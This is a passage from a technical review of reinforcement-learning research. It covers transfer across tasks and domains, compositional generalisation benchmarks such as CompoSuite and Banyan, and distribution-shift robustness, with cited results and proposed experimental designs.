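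Two task counts are too few to establish a trend, and the six-task agent probably had twice as much experience as well as twice as many tasks. The held-out tasks are also close to the training tasks. Running is mostly a change of task for a robot that can already walk. Hurdles and maze walls change the environment, but the robot, simulator and style of reward are the same.

Nauman and colleagues also compared two ways of reusing pretraining on 15 held-out tasks from Meta-World and HumanoidBench. One agent started with the pretrained network's weights, and the other started with a fresh network and all the experience gathered in pretraining. The agent with the pretrained weights learned faster, so the benefit of pretraining doesn't come simply from having more data.

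The ShadowHand results look even stronger. After practising with 85 objects, the agent handled 29 new ones with a success rate above 90%, without any change to its network. The researchers used only 300 steps of experience to choose one of the 85 learned embeddings for each new object. But many of the new objects closely resemble old ones. The agent trained with eight toy aeroplanes from one lettered series and nine sets of cups from another, and the test included one more of each. Most embeddings worked for most of the test objects, which suggests that the new shapes rarely required new behaviour.

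Joint training can hurt individual tasks even when the average improves. On 26 Atari games, it raised the mean human-normalised score from 0.667 to 0.849 but lowered the score in at least 14 games. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 960 to 105. About four-fifths of the rise in the mean came from Boxing, where the score went from −0.1 to 45.1, far above the low human reference. A transfer study should therefore report both the average and the number of tasks whose scores fell.

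Nauman and colleagues say that tasks with the same body usually help one another, while mixing bodies helps only in some cases. They trained one set of agents on a mixture of Meta-World and the Control Suite, with 80 tasks and 12 bodies, but held out no tasks in that experiment. In the transfer tests, the agents had always trained on other tasks from the same benchmark as the new ones.

### Two hundred tasks for one agent

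Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained one agent across many more domains. Their benchmark, MMBench, has 200 training tasks and 20 test tasks. The training tasks come from ten domains by their count, including the Control Suite, Meta-World, Atari and MiniArcade, a new set of simple arcade games. To let one network handle every task, the benchmark pads each observation to 128 numbers and each action to 16, and marks which numbers are in use. Each task also has a written instruction describing the agent's body and the goal.

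The agent, Newt, is model-based. It compresses the observation and the instruction into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict how actions will change that state and what rewards will follow. To choose an action, it samples 512 sequences of three actions, keeps the 64 with the best predicted results and samples new sequences close to them. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of one sequence and plans again.

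Newt also learns from demonstrations, 10 to 40 per task and 4,020 in all. It trains on them before it acts in any environment, and they make up half of the data in every later update. Hansen and colleagues recorded the demonstrations from 200 single-task agents, which they had trained for 5 million steps each, or 10 million for Atari. Training those agents took more than 1.1 billion steps in total, compared with 100 million for Newt itself.

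They then compared Newt with 200 separate agents that had the same total number of steps and no demonstrations. These are the results for five domains and for the whole benchmark:

| Domain | Newt, 20 million steps | Separate agents, 20 million | Newt, 100 million | Separate agents, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ManiSkill3 (robot tasks) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
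| Meta-World | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Box2D (two-dimensional physics games) | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Atari | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| All 200 tasks | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

The curves cross in the Control Suite and ManiSkill3, much as in the invented example. Newt leads after 20 million steps, but by 100 million the separate agents lead in all ten domains. Joint training therefore reduced performance overall, even with demonstrations. This may be because tasks interfered with each other, or because a single network of 20 million parameters, which replaced 200 separate networks, had too little capacity.

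Newt did much better as a starting point for new tasks. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on each of the 20 test tasks, without demonstrations. Its average zero-shot score was 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps on each task, Newt scored 0.868 and the agent trained from scratch scored 0.480. Newt's lead grew from 0.18 to 0.39, so the zero-shot score alone would have understated the benefit of starting from Newt.

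Whether that justifies the pretraining depends on how many tasks will use it. If an agent trained from scratch needed a hypothetical one million steps to reach 0.868, Newt would save 900,000 steps per task. The savings would equal its 100 million pretraining steps after about 111 new tasks, or about 1,370 if the steps used to produce the demonstrations are also counted.

Some zero-shot failures come from language rather than control. On six pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, Newt succeeded in 0.3% of attempts when the instruction named the object correctly. Replacing the object's name with "cube", a word from the training instructions, raised the success rate to 21%. For picking up objects, the same change lowered the success rate from 10.5% to zero. A low zero-shot score can therefore mean that the agent has a skill but doesn't connect it with the instruction.

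Hansen doesn't expect the released checkpoints to work reliably on unseen tasks without fine-tuning, according to their model card, *Newt*. That fits the scores, since 0.192 is far above zero but too low for practical use.

The test tasks span several domains and include new bodies, but Hansen and colleagues don't describe any run that kept a whole domain out of training. MiniArcade has 22 tasks, and 19 of them are training tasks. An agent tested on one of the other three would face a new game after playing many others from the same collection. Hansen and colleagues also found that larger models did better on the training tasks, up to a point, but they report transfer only for the standard model, so their results can't show whether scale improves transfer, even within familiar domains.

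### Better representations and video models

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Newt's strength comes from learning to predict, and that planning isn't necessary. Their agent, MR.Q, also learns a latent state by predicting the next state, the reward and the end of the episode. It feeds the latent state to an ordinary actor and critic, without planning.

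They pretrained both agents on MMBench's 200 training tasks for 10 million steps and fine-tuned them on 28 held-out tasks. MR.Q's zero-shot score was 0.13 and Newt's was 0.09. After 100,000 steps the scores were 0.55 and 0.48, and after 200,000 they were 0.62 and 0.55. MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. These scores aren't comparable with those of Hansen and colleagues, who used different test tasks and ten times as much pretraining.

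MR.Q may lead because its pretraining transfers better, or only because it learns faster. It also learned faster during pretraining, scoring 0.11 after 2 million steps, while Newt scored 0.08. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to train both algorithms from scratch on the held-out tasks. If MR.Q still led by 0.07 without pretraining, its pretraining would have added no more than Newt's.

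Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model to predict video. Their dataset, MMBench2, has 427 hours of recorded behaviour from 210 tasks, ten of them held out. Planning with the model gave a zero-shot score of 0.276 on the held-out tasks, compared with 0.118 for random actions. A zero-shot score needs a baseline because random actions alone scored more than 40% as high as the model here.

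Hansen and Wang traced many failures to perception. The model first compresses each image and can reconstruct it from the compressed version. Its reconstructions were about 21 decibels less accurate on unseen tasks than on familiar ones, or more than a hundred times the squared error. It sometimes reconstructed a new maze with the walls of one from training, so any plan would have been for the wrong maze. Wan 2.1, a general image compressor trained on far more data, was equally accurate on familiar and unseen tasks. Training on data from outside control may therefore help with perception, although Hansen and Wang compared only the quality of the images.

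Fine-tuning on 50 recordings per task from experts or human players raised the score to 0.362, while fine-tuning on 50 recordings of random behaviour lowered it to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

All ten held-out tasks come from domains that the model trained on. They include catching a ball in a cup, from the Control Suite, and a reaching task from MiniArcade. A large model can therefore fail at a task in a familiar domain just because the task looks unfamiliar.

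### From robots to buildings

*Building2Building* tests transfer in the control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It has 6,000 simulated environments, 1,000 for each of six building types, from single-zone houses to medium-sized offices. The agent observes the weather, the time, the indoor temperatures and the energy use. It controls equipment such as fans and dampers, with 2 controls in a house and 36 in a medium office. It loses reward when rooms are too warm or too cold and, in some tasks, when the equipment uses energy.

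The benchmark separates four kinds of change:

- In goal adaptation, the building stays the same, but the target temperatures or the penalty for energy use change.
- In dynamics adaptation, the agent moves to another building of the same type, with a different climate, size or insulation.
- In action-space transfer, the building stays the same, but the agent gains or loses controls.
- In cross-domain generalisation, the agent trains on one type of building and is tested on another, for example a shop and then a warehouse.

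An experiment on dynamics adaptation tested two agents on controlling temperature in 100 houses they had not trained on. Both trained on a changing selection of other houses, but only the second received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. Both kept temperatures near the target in most houses but did badly in a few. The second agent did better than the first, though worse than 100 specialists that had each trained on one of the test houses. An average over the houses would partly hide the few failures, which could matter most to the people living in the affected houses.

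Different building types have different numbers of sensors and controls, so a network with a fixed number of inputs and outputs can't handle them all. The benchmark describes each building as a graph whose nodes are rooms and pieces of equipment. A transformer, a network that can process a varying number of items, chooses an action for each controllable node. The researchers trained one agent on shops, restaurants, and small and medium offices, and tested it on 20 unseen buildings. It beat a conventional controller in some of them.

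Under the stricter definition, this is transfer within one domain, though the researchers present it as cross-domain. All the buildings share a simulator, a way of describing equipment and a kind of problem. The test buildings were new, but the researchers don't identify any as a new type. The benchmark's planned test of transfer from small to medium offices would be harder, because the heating systems work differently and the agent would have to coordinate equipment that affects several rooms at once.

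### Leaving out a whole domain

The held-out tests differ in what was new to the agent and in what the researchers compared it with:

| Study | Held-out test | What was new | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauman and colleagues | 64 tasks in five benchmarks | Goals, objects, terrain and games | Agents from scratch |
| Hansen and colleagues | 20 tasks | Tasks and bodies | Agents from scratch |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | 28 tasks | Tasks | Newt |
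| Hansen and Wang | 10 tasks | Tasks and appearance | Random actions |
| *Building2Building* | 20 buildings | Size, climate and construction | Conventional controller |

To test cross-domain transfer directly, researchers would leave a whole domain out of pretraining and then test the agent on tasks from that domain. They would repeat this for each domain in turn, so the method is called leave-one-domain-out testing. The comparison needs three agents: one with no pretraining, one pretrained on all the other domains, and one pretrained on every domain but not on the test tasks. The two pretrained agents should be pretrained for the same number of steps, so that leaving out a domain doesn't also reduce the amount of experience.

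Testing an agent pretrained without the test domain would show how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from other domains. After 100,000 steps, Newt scored 0.868, which was 0.39 higher than an agent trained from scratch. If the agent pretrained without the test domain scored 0.52 on the same tasks, only 0.04 of that lead would come from other domains, and the other 0.35 would depend on familiarity with the test domain. If it scored 0.80, most of the lead would come from other domains. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

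Researchers would first have to decide which domains are really separate. MMBench counts the Control Suite and its extension as two domains, though they share a simulator and several bodies. ManiSkill3 includes its own versions of tasks from the Control Suite and Gym, and a four-legged "ant" appears in three of the ten collections. An agent trained without the Control Suite could therefore still practise with many of the same bodies. It would be safer to leave related collections out of training together, such as all the robot arms or all the arcade games, though this gives only four or five groups.

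Domains can also share an observation format without sharing what its entries mean. In MMBench's padded observations, the same position may hold a joint angle in one domain and a byte of an Atari console's memory in another. An agent that has never seen a domain can't know what the numbers mean, so its zero-shot score is likely to be close to chance. In that case, steps to a threshold and final scores would be more informative. Camera images and graphs give the agent a better chance of recognising something familiar. An agent pretrained on MMBench couldn't run a medium office in Building2Building without changes to its network, because the office has 36 controls and MMBench allows for only 16.

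This test would take considerable but feasible amounts of compute. Hansen and colleagues estimate that one Newt run of 100 million steps takes 4.6 days on two high-end graphics cards. Leaving out each of four groups in turn, with five seeds per group, would take 92 days on one machine with two such cards, or less than a week on 20 machines. The results would give a first, rough estimate of how much the benefit of pretraining varies between domains.

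Researchers would have to repeat the test with several model sizes to learn how scale affects transfer. If the lead of the agent pretrained on other domains over the best agent trained from scratch grows with model size, scale improves cross-domain transfer. If the lead grows only for the agent that has practised in the test domain, larger models are mainly getting better at the domains they train on.

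## Testing whether agents recombine what they have learned

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new combinations of parts that the agent has already met separately. It is narrower than what transfer experiments often test, where the held-out task contains something the agent has never met, such as a new object or maze. A robot that has learned to push a box and to put a plate on a shelf should also be able to push the plate. Open-world settings require this ability because nobody can train an agent on every combination. For example, ten robots, ten objects, ten obstacles and ten goals make 10,000 tasks.

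Researchers test for it in three ways:

- New combinations: a familiar arm has to move a familiar object to a familiar goal, but the agent has never practised those three together.
- Longer chains: the agent has to carry out more steps in a row than any training task required, such as six after training on at most four.
- Stitching: the agent has to join pieces of separate experiences, such as walking from A to C after practising only the trips from A to B and from B to C.

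An agent can pass one test of recombination and fail another. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) distinguishes combining parts at once from carrying out skills one after another. A robot reaching round a wall for a plate has to suit every movement to its own arm, the wall and the plate together, whereas a robot taking something from a drawer first opens the drawer and then reaches in. According to the survey, researchers have no agreed procedure for measuring composition, so a score means little without a description of what the test held out from training.

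### Holding out combinations from a grid

Suppose a benchmark has three arms, three objects and three goals, which make 27 tasks. This table gives nine of them for training, with the goal in each cell:

| | Box | Plate | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | Push | Shelf | Bin |
| Arm B | Shelf | Bin | Push |
| Arm C | Bin | Push | Shelf |

In the nine training tasks, every arm, object and goal appears three times, and every pair of parts appears exactly once. The other 18 tasks are held out. One held-out task is to push the plate with arm A. In training, the agent has used arm A on the plate for a different goal, pushed the box with arm A, and pushed the plate with arm C.

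A careless split can make the result impossible to interpret. If the agent trains only on arm A pushing the box, arm B putting the plate on the shelf and arm C putting the dumbbell in the bin, it still encounters every arm, object and action. But it can get a perfect training score by learning one routine for each arm and ignoring the rest of the instruction. When it fails on the other 24 tasks, researchers can't tell whether it is unable to combine parts or just had no reason to learn how.

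A split can also be too easy. Suppose the agent trains on 26 of the 27 tasks, and the one left out is arm A pushing the plate. If the same movement pushes a box and a plate, the agent can pass by treating the plate as a box. Researchers can check for this by calling the plate a box in the instruction. If the agent succeeds just as often, the task doesn't test whether it has combined the right parts.

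Tests of recombination sometimes include a part that the agent never learned. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a robot had to place a bookmark and then a pen on an open book. Two policies trained on robot data failed in all ten attempts each, while a frontier AI agent succeeded in all ten. The policies' average scores imply that one completed the first step, placing the bookmark, in about eight attempts and the other in about seven. However, their training data showed a pen being placed in a holder or on a ruler, never on a book, so the failures may not be due to sequencing alone. The robot benchmark in *One Word, Different Action* (2026) deals with this problem by scoring a combined task only if the robot has already solved each part separately.

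### How many combinations an agent needs

The best evidence on coverage comes from imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrations instead of learning from rewards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, used 64 tasks in which a simulated robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. They varied the number of training tasks but kept the total number of demonstrations the same, so agents trained on more tasks didn't also have more data.

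Success on the held-out tasks was 0.8% with 4 training tasks, 23.9% with 8 and 82.3% with 16. The models' errors on their training tasks were almost the same in all three cases. The researchers made sure that every object, container and button appeared in training, so each must have appeared exactly once in the four-task set, as in the careless three-task split above.

Agents trained on the same number of tasks did better on held-out tasks when they had seen more of the pairs of parts in them, and this explained much of the variation in success. Agents trained on a set of 16 tasks that covers every pair exactly once succeeded 78.2% of the time on the other 48, compared with 78.6% overall for agents trained on all 64. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set worked better than the full set because each task got more demonstrations. The researchers expect that longer tasks may require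 training sets that cover triples as well as pairs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much an agent's error can rise on held-out combinations. The bound adds up three differences between training and testing: how often each part occurs, which other parts accompany it, and which situations and actions follow from a given instruction. The second term is a distance between two probability distributions, from 0 to 2. If the test covers all 64 tasks equally, this term is 1.875 for the four-task training set and 1.5 for the training set that covers every pair. Success rises from under 1% to 78% between these two sets, but the term changes little, so the bound is too loose to predict how many training combinations are enough.

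An agent can fail on a new combination of skills even when it has each of them. In one case, fine-tuning with a single demonstration per task raised success from 0.4% to 54.7%. Those tasks no longer count as held-out, but one example is unlikely to teach a robot to grasp, place and press from scratch. The agent probably had the skills already and chose the wrong ones for the instruction.

Combinations of robots and skills are harder, because the same command has different effects on different bodies. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, trained three imitation policies on several robots and skills but left some pairings out. In the standard version, the policy outputs joint angles for whichever robot it controls. In their own version, the policy outputs a shared code, and a separate decoder for each robot turns it into joint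 angles. They trained each decoder to put its robot's tool in the same position as the demonstrating robot's tool, using the known geometry of both arms. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Simulator | Joint angles, seen pairings | Joint angles, missing pairings | Shared code, seen pairings | Shared code, missing pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | RoboTwin | 97.1 | 17.0 | 97.4 | 33.6 |
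| OpenWAM | RoboTwin | 75.3 | 34.8 | 78.7 | 46.5 |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 82.9 | 9.7 | 84.0 | 29.8 |
| π0.5 | ManiSkill3 | 82.8 | 3.1 | 79.7 | 35.9 |
| OpenWAM | ManiSkill3 | 80.4 | 11.6 | 81.3 | 43.5 |
| FastWAM | ManiSkill3 | 78.9 | 5.4 | 80.1 | 28.6 |

The shared code barely changed success on seen pairings but greatly improved it on missing ones. With joint angles on RoboTwin, π0.5 was the best of the three policies on seen pairings and OpenWAM the worst, but OpenWAM succeeded twice as often as π0.5 on missing ones. A scaling study that compared models only on the tasks they trained on could therefore pick a model that does worse on missing pairings.

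### CompoSuite

CompoSuite, released in 2022, applies the grid design to reinforcement learning. Each task combines one of four simulated robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives, for a total of 256 tasks. The agent receives the positions of everything in the scene and a code that identifies the four parts of its task. In pushing tasks, the episode ends if the robot lifts the object, so an agent can't pass by carrying it.

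For *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023) recorded a million steps of behaviour for each task and tested how well agents could learn from the recordings. In the easier split, agents trained on 224 tasks and were tested on the other 32. In the harder one, they trained on 56 tasks, only one of which used the IIWA robot arm, and were tested on the other 63 IIWA tasks. The table gives success rates with recordings of expert behaviour. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, while IQL also learns from the rewards. The modular versions have a separate small network for each arm, object, obstacle and objective.

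| Method | 224 training tasks | 32 held-out tasks | 56 training tasks, one with the IIWA | 63 held-out IIWA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| IQL | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Modular behavioural cloning | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Modular IQL | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

In the harder split, all four methods did well in training and badly on new combinations. The same happened when the rare part was an object, an obstacle or an objective, and in those cases success on new combinations never exceeded 0.25. But the harder split also has a quarter as many training tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer tasks from the effect of one part being rare.

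In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (Pham, Hussing and colleagues, 2025), the number of training tasks mattered even when the researchers didn't make any part rare. They trained a network to generate recordings for 32 held-out tasks, trained policies on those recordings and compared their returns with those of policies trained on real ones. With more than 182 training tasks, the policies trained on generated recordings fell short by less than 15% on average. Returns were still high with 98 tasks, but the shortfall grew steeply with 56.

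*A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) uses another split, which holds out all 16 tasks that pair the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object. The agent trains on the other 240 tasks, which include many with the Panda and many with the wall, but none with both. It therefore trains on 94% of the tasks, compared with 88% in Hussing and colleagues' easier split. The test may still be harder, which the share of tasks seen in training would not show on its own.

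Pham and colleagues also tried to make composition work with few tasks. They trained a network on recordings from 14 of the 64 tasks for one arm. The network had a separate component for each object, obstacle and objective, and learned how to connect them. It then generated about a million synthetic steps for each of the remaining tasks, and an offline algorithm trained a policy on those steps. If the policy succeeded often enough in the simulator, they added the synthetic data it had learned from to the network's training set for the next round.

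After four rounds, average success on 32 test tasks was 55%, up by 22 percentage points. RLPD, a standard algorithm, almost never succeeded, even with the same 14 sets of recordings and 100,000 steps of practice on each test task. This is good evidence that a network built around the parts of a task can learn to combine them from sparse data. However, the result isn't purely zero-shot, because the method used about 20,000 simulator steps per task to decide which synthetic data to keep, and the score counts the best policy found along the way.

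### Stitching short trips into long ones

Wang and colleagues, who trained networks of up to 1,024 layers, included a small stitching test in which a simulated ant had to walk through a U-shaped maze. The ant trained on goals at most 3 units from its starting point, then was tested on goals up to 6 units away on the other side of a wall. No test pair of start and goal had appeared in training. The 4-layer agent reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. The 16-layer agent had moderate success, and the 64-layer agent did best, sometimes reaching the hardest goal.

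Deeper networks may just be better at interpolating between nearby goals, without joining any trips together. This could explain success at 4 units, which is only slightly beyond the training range. This explanation is less plausible for the far goals, because an agent that judged progress by straight-line distance would walk into the wall.

Maps of the critic's estimates support this argument. They come from a related maze where the ant has to start by walking away from its goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places near the start, which are close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. The 64-layer critic's values were highest at the goal and fell gradually with distance from it along the actual route. The deeper network seems to have learned the shape of the maze. However, the maps don't come from the agents trained on short trips, so they don't show how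 those agents reached the far goals.

A second possible explanation is that the agents learned from long trips directly instead of stitching short ones together. The 3-unit limit applied only to the goals the agent received, so an ant that missed its goal could wander 5 units. Contrastive reinforcement learning uses the places an agent reaches as goals, so the agent could learn from that 5-unit trip. Deeper agents explore more widely, so they may have collected more of these long trips.

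Training on a fixed dataset removes the effect of exploration, but the results are mixed. The one OGBench dataset where depth slightly helped contrastive learning is an ant maze designed to require stitching. On the same dataset, depth also helped an algorithm that imitates recorded actions leading to a goal. Depth didn't help a different algorithm, QRL, on another stitching dataset with a much larger maze.

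Two changes to the original experiment would help settle the question. Researchers could delete every trip longer than 3 units from the training data and see whether the 64-layer agent still reached the far goals. They could also remove all practice around the bend of the maze. An agent that joins short trips should then fail because it lacks a necessary piece, while one that interpolates from nearby goals should be less affected. Longer mazes would also help, because a 6-unit route may need only two or three pieces.

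### Controlling diversity in Banyan

Large numbers of tasks don't show which kind of variety an agent benefits from. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a benchmark called Banyan to find out. An agent moves around a 6×6 grid, where it picks up, transforms and combines objects until it has made a goal object. A task has three parts, which researchers can vary separately:

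- The layout sets the positions of the walls and the starting objects.
- The dependency tree, or topology, is the shape of the recipe: how many steps it has, which steps combine two objects and which transform one.
- The object assignment determines which objects fill the places in that recipe.

For example, an agent might have to combine a key with a ball, then combine the result with a box. Starting with two different objects changes the assignment. Making two intermediate objects separately and then combining them requires a different tree. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal object but not the recipe. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it wastes a needed object in a wrong combination, it receives −1 and the episode ends.

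In the first experiments, agents trained for 100 million steps on one set of tasks and then for another 100 million on a second set with new layouts, object assignments or trees. Seth and colleagues measured the effect of the change by the transfer gap:

Δ = success at the start of the new set − success at the end of the old set

The gap is −0.5 if success drops from 80% at the end of the old set to 30% at the start of the new one, and zero if success stays the same.

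More variety in the first set brought the gap closer to zero for all three parts of the task. The number of layouts or object assignments ranged from 1 to 10,000, and the number of trees from 1 to 256. The result held for both PPO and PQN, a value-based algorithm. PQN's prediction errors at the start of the second set were also smaller after more varied training.

Agents that had trained on many trees also did better on the first set after training on the second, while more layouts or object assignments had no visible effect on this. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse one order of steps with new walls and objects, but has to learn a new order for each tree. New trees are therefore the most direct test of composition in Banyan.

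They repeated the experiment in a simple continuous-control task, where the agent steers a point to carry objects to a place where they combine. As the number of object assignments in training rose from 1 to 1,000, the gap shrank from about −0.95 to −0.5. It was still large with the most varied training, although these recipes had a depth of only 1 or 2, compared with up to 6 in the grid world.

The transfer gap measures how much performance carries over to new tasks, but it can mislead unless researchers also report success rates. An agent whose success rate drops from 90% to 75% on new tasks has a gap of −0.15, while one that stays at 50% has a gap of zero, but the first agent is better at the new tasks.

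### When too much diversity slows later learning

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row. Each set had n trees and n layouts, so with n = 256 there were 65,536 combinations at the greatest depth. The agents kept learning throughout, with 100 million steps per set. As in the first experiments, greater variety brought the transfer gap close to zero at every change. But above n = 16, it also lowered the success rate that agents reached by the end:

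| Trees and layouts per set | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the end of the tenth set | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

With n = 16, success rose from 0.69 at the end of the first set to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With n = 256, it was 0.79 after the third set and only 0.81 after the tenth. Yet these agents kept improving on the first set, from 0.77 to 0.93, without returning to it. They seem to have improved at what the sets had in common while learning less of what was specific to each new set.

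The fixed training budget could be part of the explanation. If every episode ran to its limit of 256 steps, an agent with n = 256 would meet each of the deepest combinations about once per set, compared with about 250 times for n = 16. Agents also had to learn new rules about which objects combine, as well as new arrangements of known parts, because the researchers excluded combinations of input objects that had appeared in earlier sets. A larger set has more of these rules to learn.

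But a shortage of practice doesn't explain everything. The first and tenth sets had equal training time, yet agents with n = 256 ended with 0.93 on the first and 0.81 on the tenth. Seth and colleagues suggest a primacy bias, in which the features an agent learns early shape everything it learns later, but they haven't tested this directly. One test would be giving the agents more steps per set. If the plateau disappeared, the training budget would be the main cause.

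None of the remedies they tried restored steady improvement at high diversity:

- Continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used parts of the network to keep it able to learn, didn't remove the plateau.
- Replay, which sends the agent back to an earlier set for some extra training, didn't either.
- A separate output layer for each set made success fall to about 0.1 at every change, and the agents no longer got better at the first set.
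- Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer gave the same pattern.

Larger networks didn't help either. The researchers tried 16 combinations of sizes, with memory layers of 256 to 2,048 units and output networks 1,024 to 8,192 units wide. At every size, agents learned least over the sequence when diversity was highest. This negative result is some of the most direct evidence on whether scale helps an agent keep learning from varied tasks. But the researchers chose the learning rate by testing networks at the small end of this range, so the largest ones may have been poorly tuned.

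### Kinetix and XLand-MiniGrid

Seth and colleagues repeated the ten-set experiment in Kinetix to see whether the pattern depends on Banyan's recipes. Kinetix is a two-dimensional physics simulator that procedurally generates millions of tasks. Each task is a random arrangement of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one. They removed tasks that an agent could solve within 64 steps by doing nothing.

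Success rates in Kinetix were lower than in Banyan, but the pattern was the same. Agents with a moderate number of tasks per set kept improving, while those with 65,536 levelled off. After all ten sets, agents with 1 or 256 tasks per set had become much worse at the first set, while those with 65,536 had become better at it. This trade-off isn't limited to grid worlds. Kinetix tests recombination less strictly than Banyan, because a random new scene may not be a new combination of parts that the agent has practised separately.

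XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world benchmark from 2024, also generates a very large number of tasks. According to Seth and colleagues, earlier work with it showed that agents can solve held-out games without further learning when those games are built from the same elements as their training games. They add that the benchmark wasn't designed to vary the amount and kind of diversity separately. If agents improve with more tasks, the improvement could therefore come from new layouts, new objects or new rules.

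### What a scaling study has to report

To find out whether scale improves composition, researchers need to measure success rates at each model size for different chain lengths and different shares of combinations seen in training. An average over all test tasks isn't enough, because larger models may raise it just by being more reliable at the individual parts.

Chains show the problem most clearly. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a chain of L steps with probability pᴸ. Suppose a small model succeeds at 95% of steps and a large one at 99%:

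| Steps in the chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Large model | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The large model leads by 26 points at eight steps, although neither model has any special difficulty joining steps. If the large model completed only 80% of eight-step chains, it would still beat the small one, but it would do worse than its single-step success rate predicts. Researchers should therefore report the single-step success rate, p, and compare the measured success rate at each chain length, L, with pᴸ.

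The study should also state the longest chain in training. Banyan's training sets all include recipes of depth 1 to 6, so the published results don't test whether agents can complete longer chains than they practised. Training on depths 1 to 4 and testing on depths 5 and 6 would test this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that even language models don't reliably learn to combine skills from practising them separately, so it also matters whether training includes any chains at all.

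A useful measure of recombination is the share of possible combinations an agent has to train on before it reaches a chosen success rate on the rest. Suppose a small model has to train on half of all combinations to succeed at 70% of the others, while a model 100 times larger needs only a tenth. Scaling up would then reduce how many combinations an agent has to see. If both need half, the larger model isn't recombining parts any better, even if it scores higher on its training tasks.

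The number of combinations matters as well as the share used in training. Pham and colleagues trained on 14 of 64 tasks and on 56 of 256, 22% in both cases, but a network without separate components came closer to the performance of their compositional network in the larger set. Researchers should also report which pairs appear in training and, like Wang, Wu and colleagues, keep the total amount of data fixed when they vary the share.

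Existing experiments cover only parts of this. The stitching test compares three network depths but uses just a few goals in one maze. Seth and colleagues come closest, with three levels of diversity at 16 network sizes, but they average success over recipe depths from 1 to 6. A study with four model sizes, four shares of combinations and five seeds would take 80 training runs. Measuring the effect of chain length would require no extra training, because researchers can test each trained agent on chains of every length.

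## Testing robustness to distribution shift

An agent can fail at a task it has practised for a long time when conditions change, for example if the floor is wetter, a motor has worn, or someone has moved the camera. Researchers test for this by changing the conditions after training and measuring how much performance drops. The result depends on which conditions they change and how they measure the drop. The most obvious measure, the difference between the scores in the original and changed conditions, can grow even while an agent improves in both.

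### Contexts and the generalisation gap

The usual formal description is the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context c to the ordinary Markov decision process. The context stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes. It can represent floor friction, a robot's mass, the lighting or the layout of a level. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the context affect the starting state, the transition rule, the reward and the agent's observations. Each value of c selects one member of a family of environments and tasks. In Procgen, c is the number that seeds the level generator. In medicine, it could be the patient, since two patients can react differently to the same drug.

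Researchers choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. If J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c, the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = E_train[J(π, c)] − E_test[J(π, c)]

where E_train and E_test are averages over the training and test contexts. An agent that averages 800 in training and 600 in testing has a gap of 200. Like the transfer gap in Banyan, this one can be zero for an agent that does equally badly everywhere, so Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

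Test contexts can be harder as well as unfamiliar, and the gap combines both effects. A simulated cheetah may run slowly on ice even after long training there. To separate the two effects, researchers need a reference agent trained in the test contexts.

It also matters whether the agent can observe the context. If it can't see that the floor is icy, it needs either enough memory to notice its feet slipping and adjust, or one way of running that works on every floor.

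### Kinds of shift

Changes to the context fall into four broad kinds:

- An appearance shift changes what the agent sees, such as the background or lighting, but leaves the physics and the reward alone.
- A dynamics shift changes how the world responds to actions, for example through a heavier body or a weaker motor.
- A reward or goal shift changes what counts as success. A fair test has to tell the agent about the new goal, for instance in an instruction.
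- An interface shift changes the form or meaning of observations and actions, such as the number of controls or how often the agent can act.

The boundaries between types of shift aren't sharp. If a robot's commands come out rotated by ten degrees, both its interface and the way the world responds to its actions have changed. Kirk and colleagues assume that the set of actions stays fixed, so their version of the formalism doesn't cover a robot that gains an extra joint.

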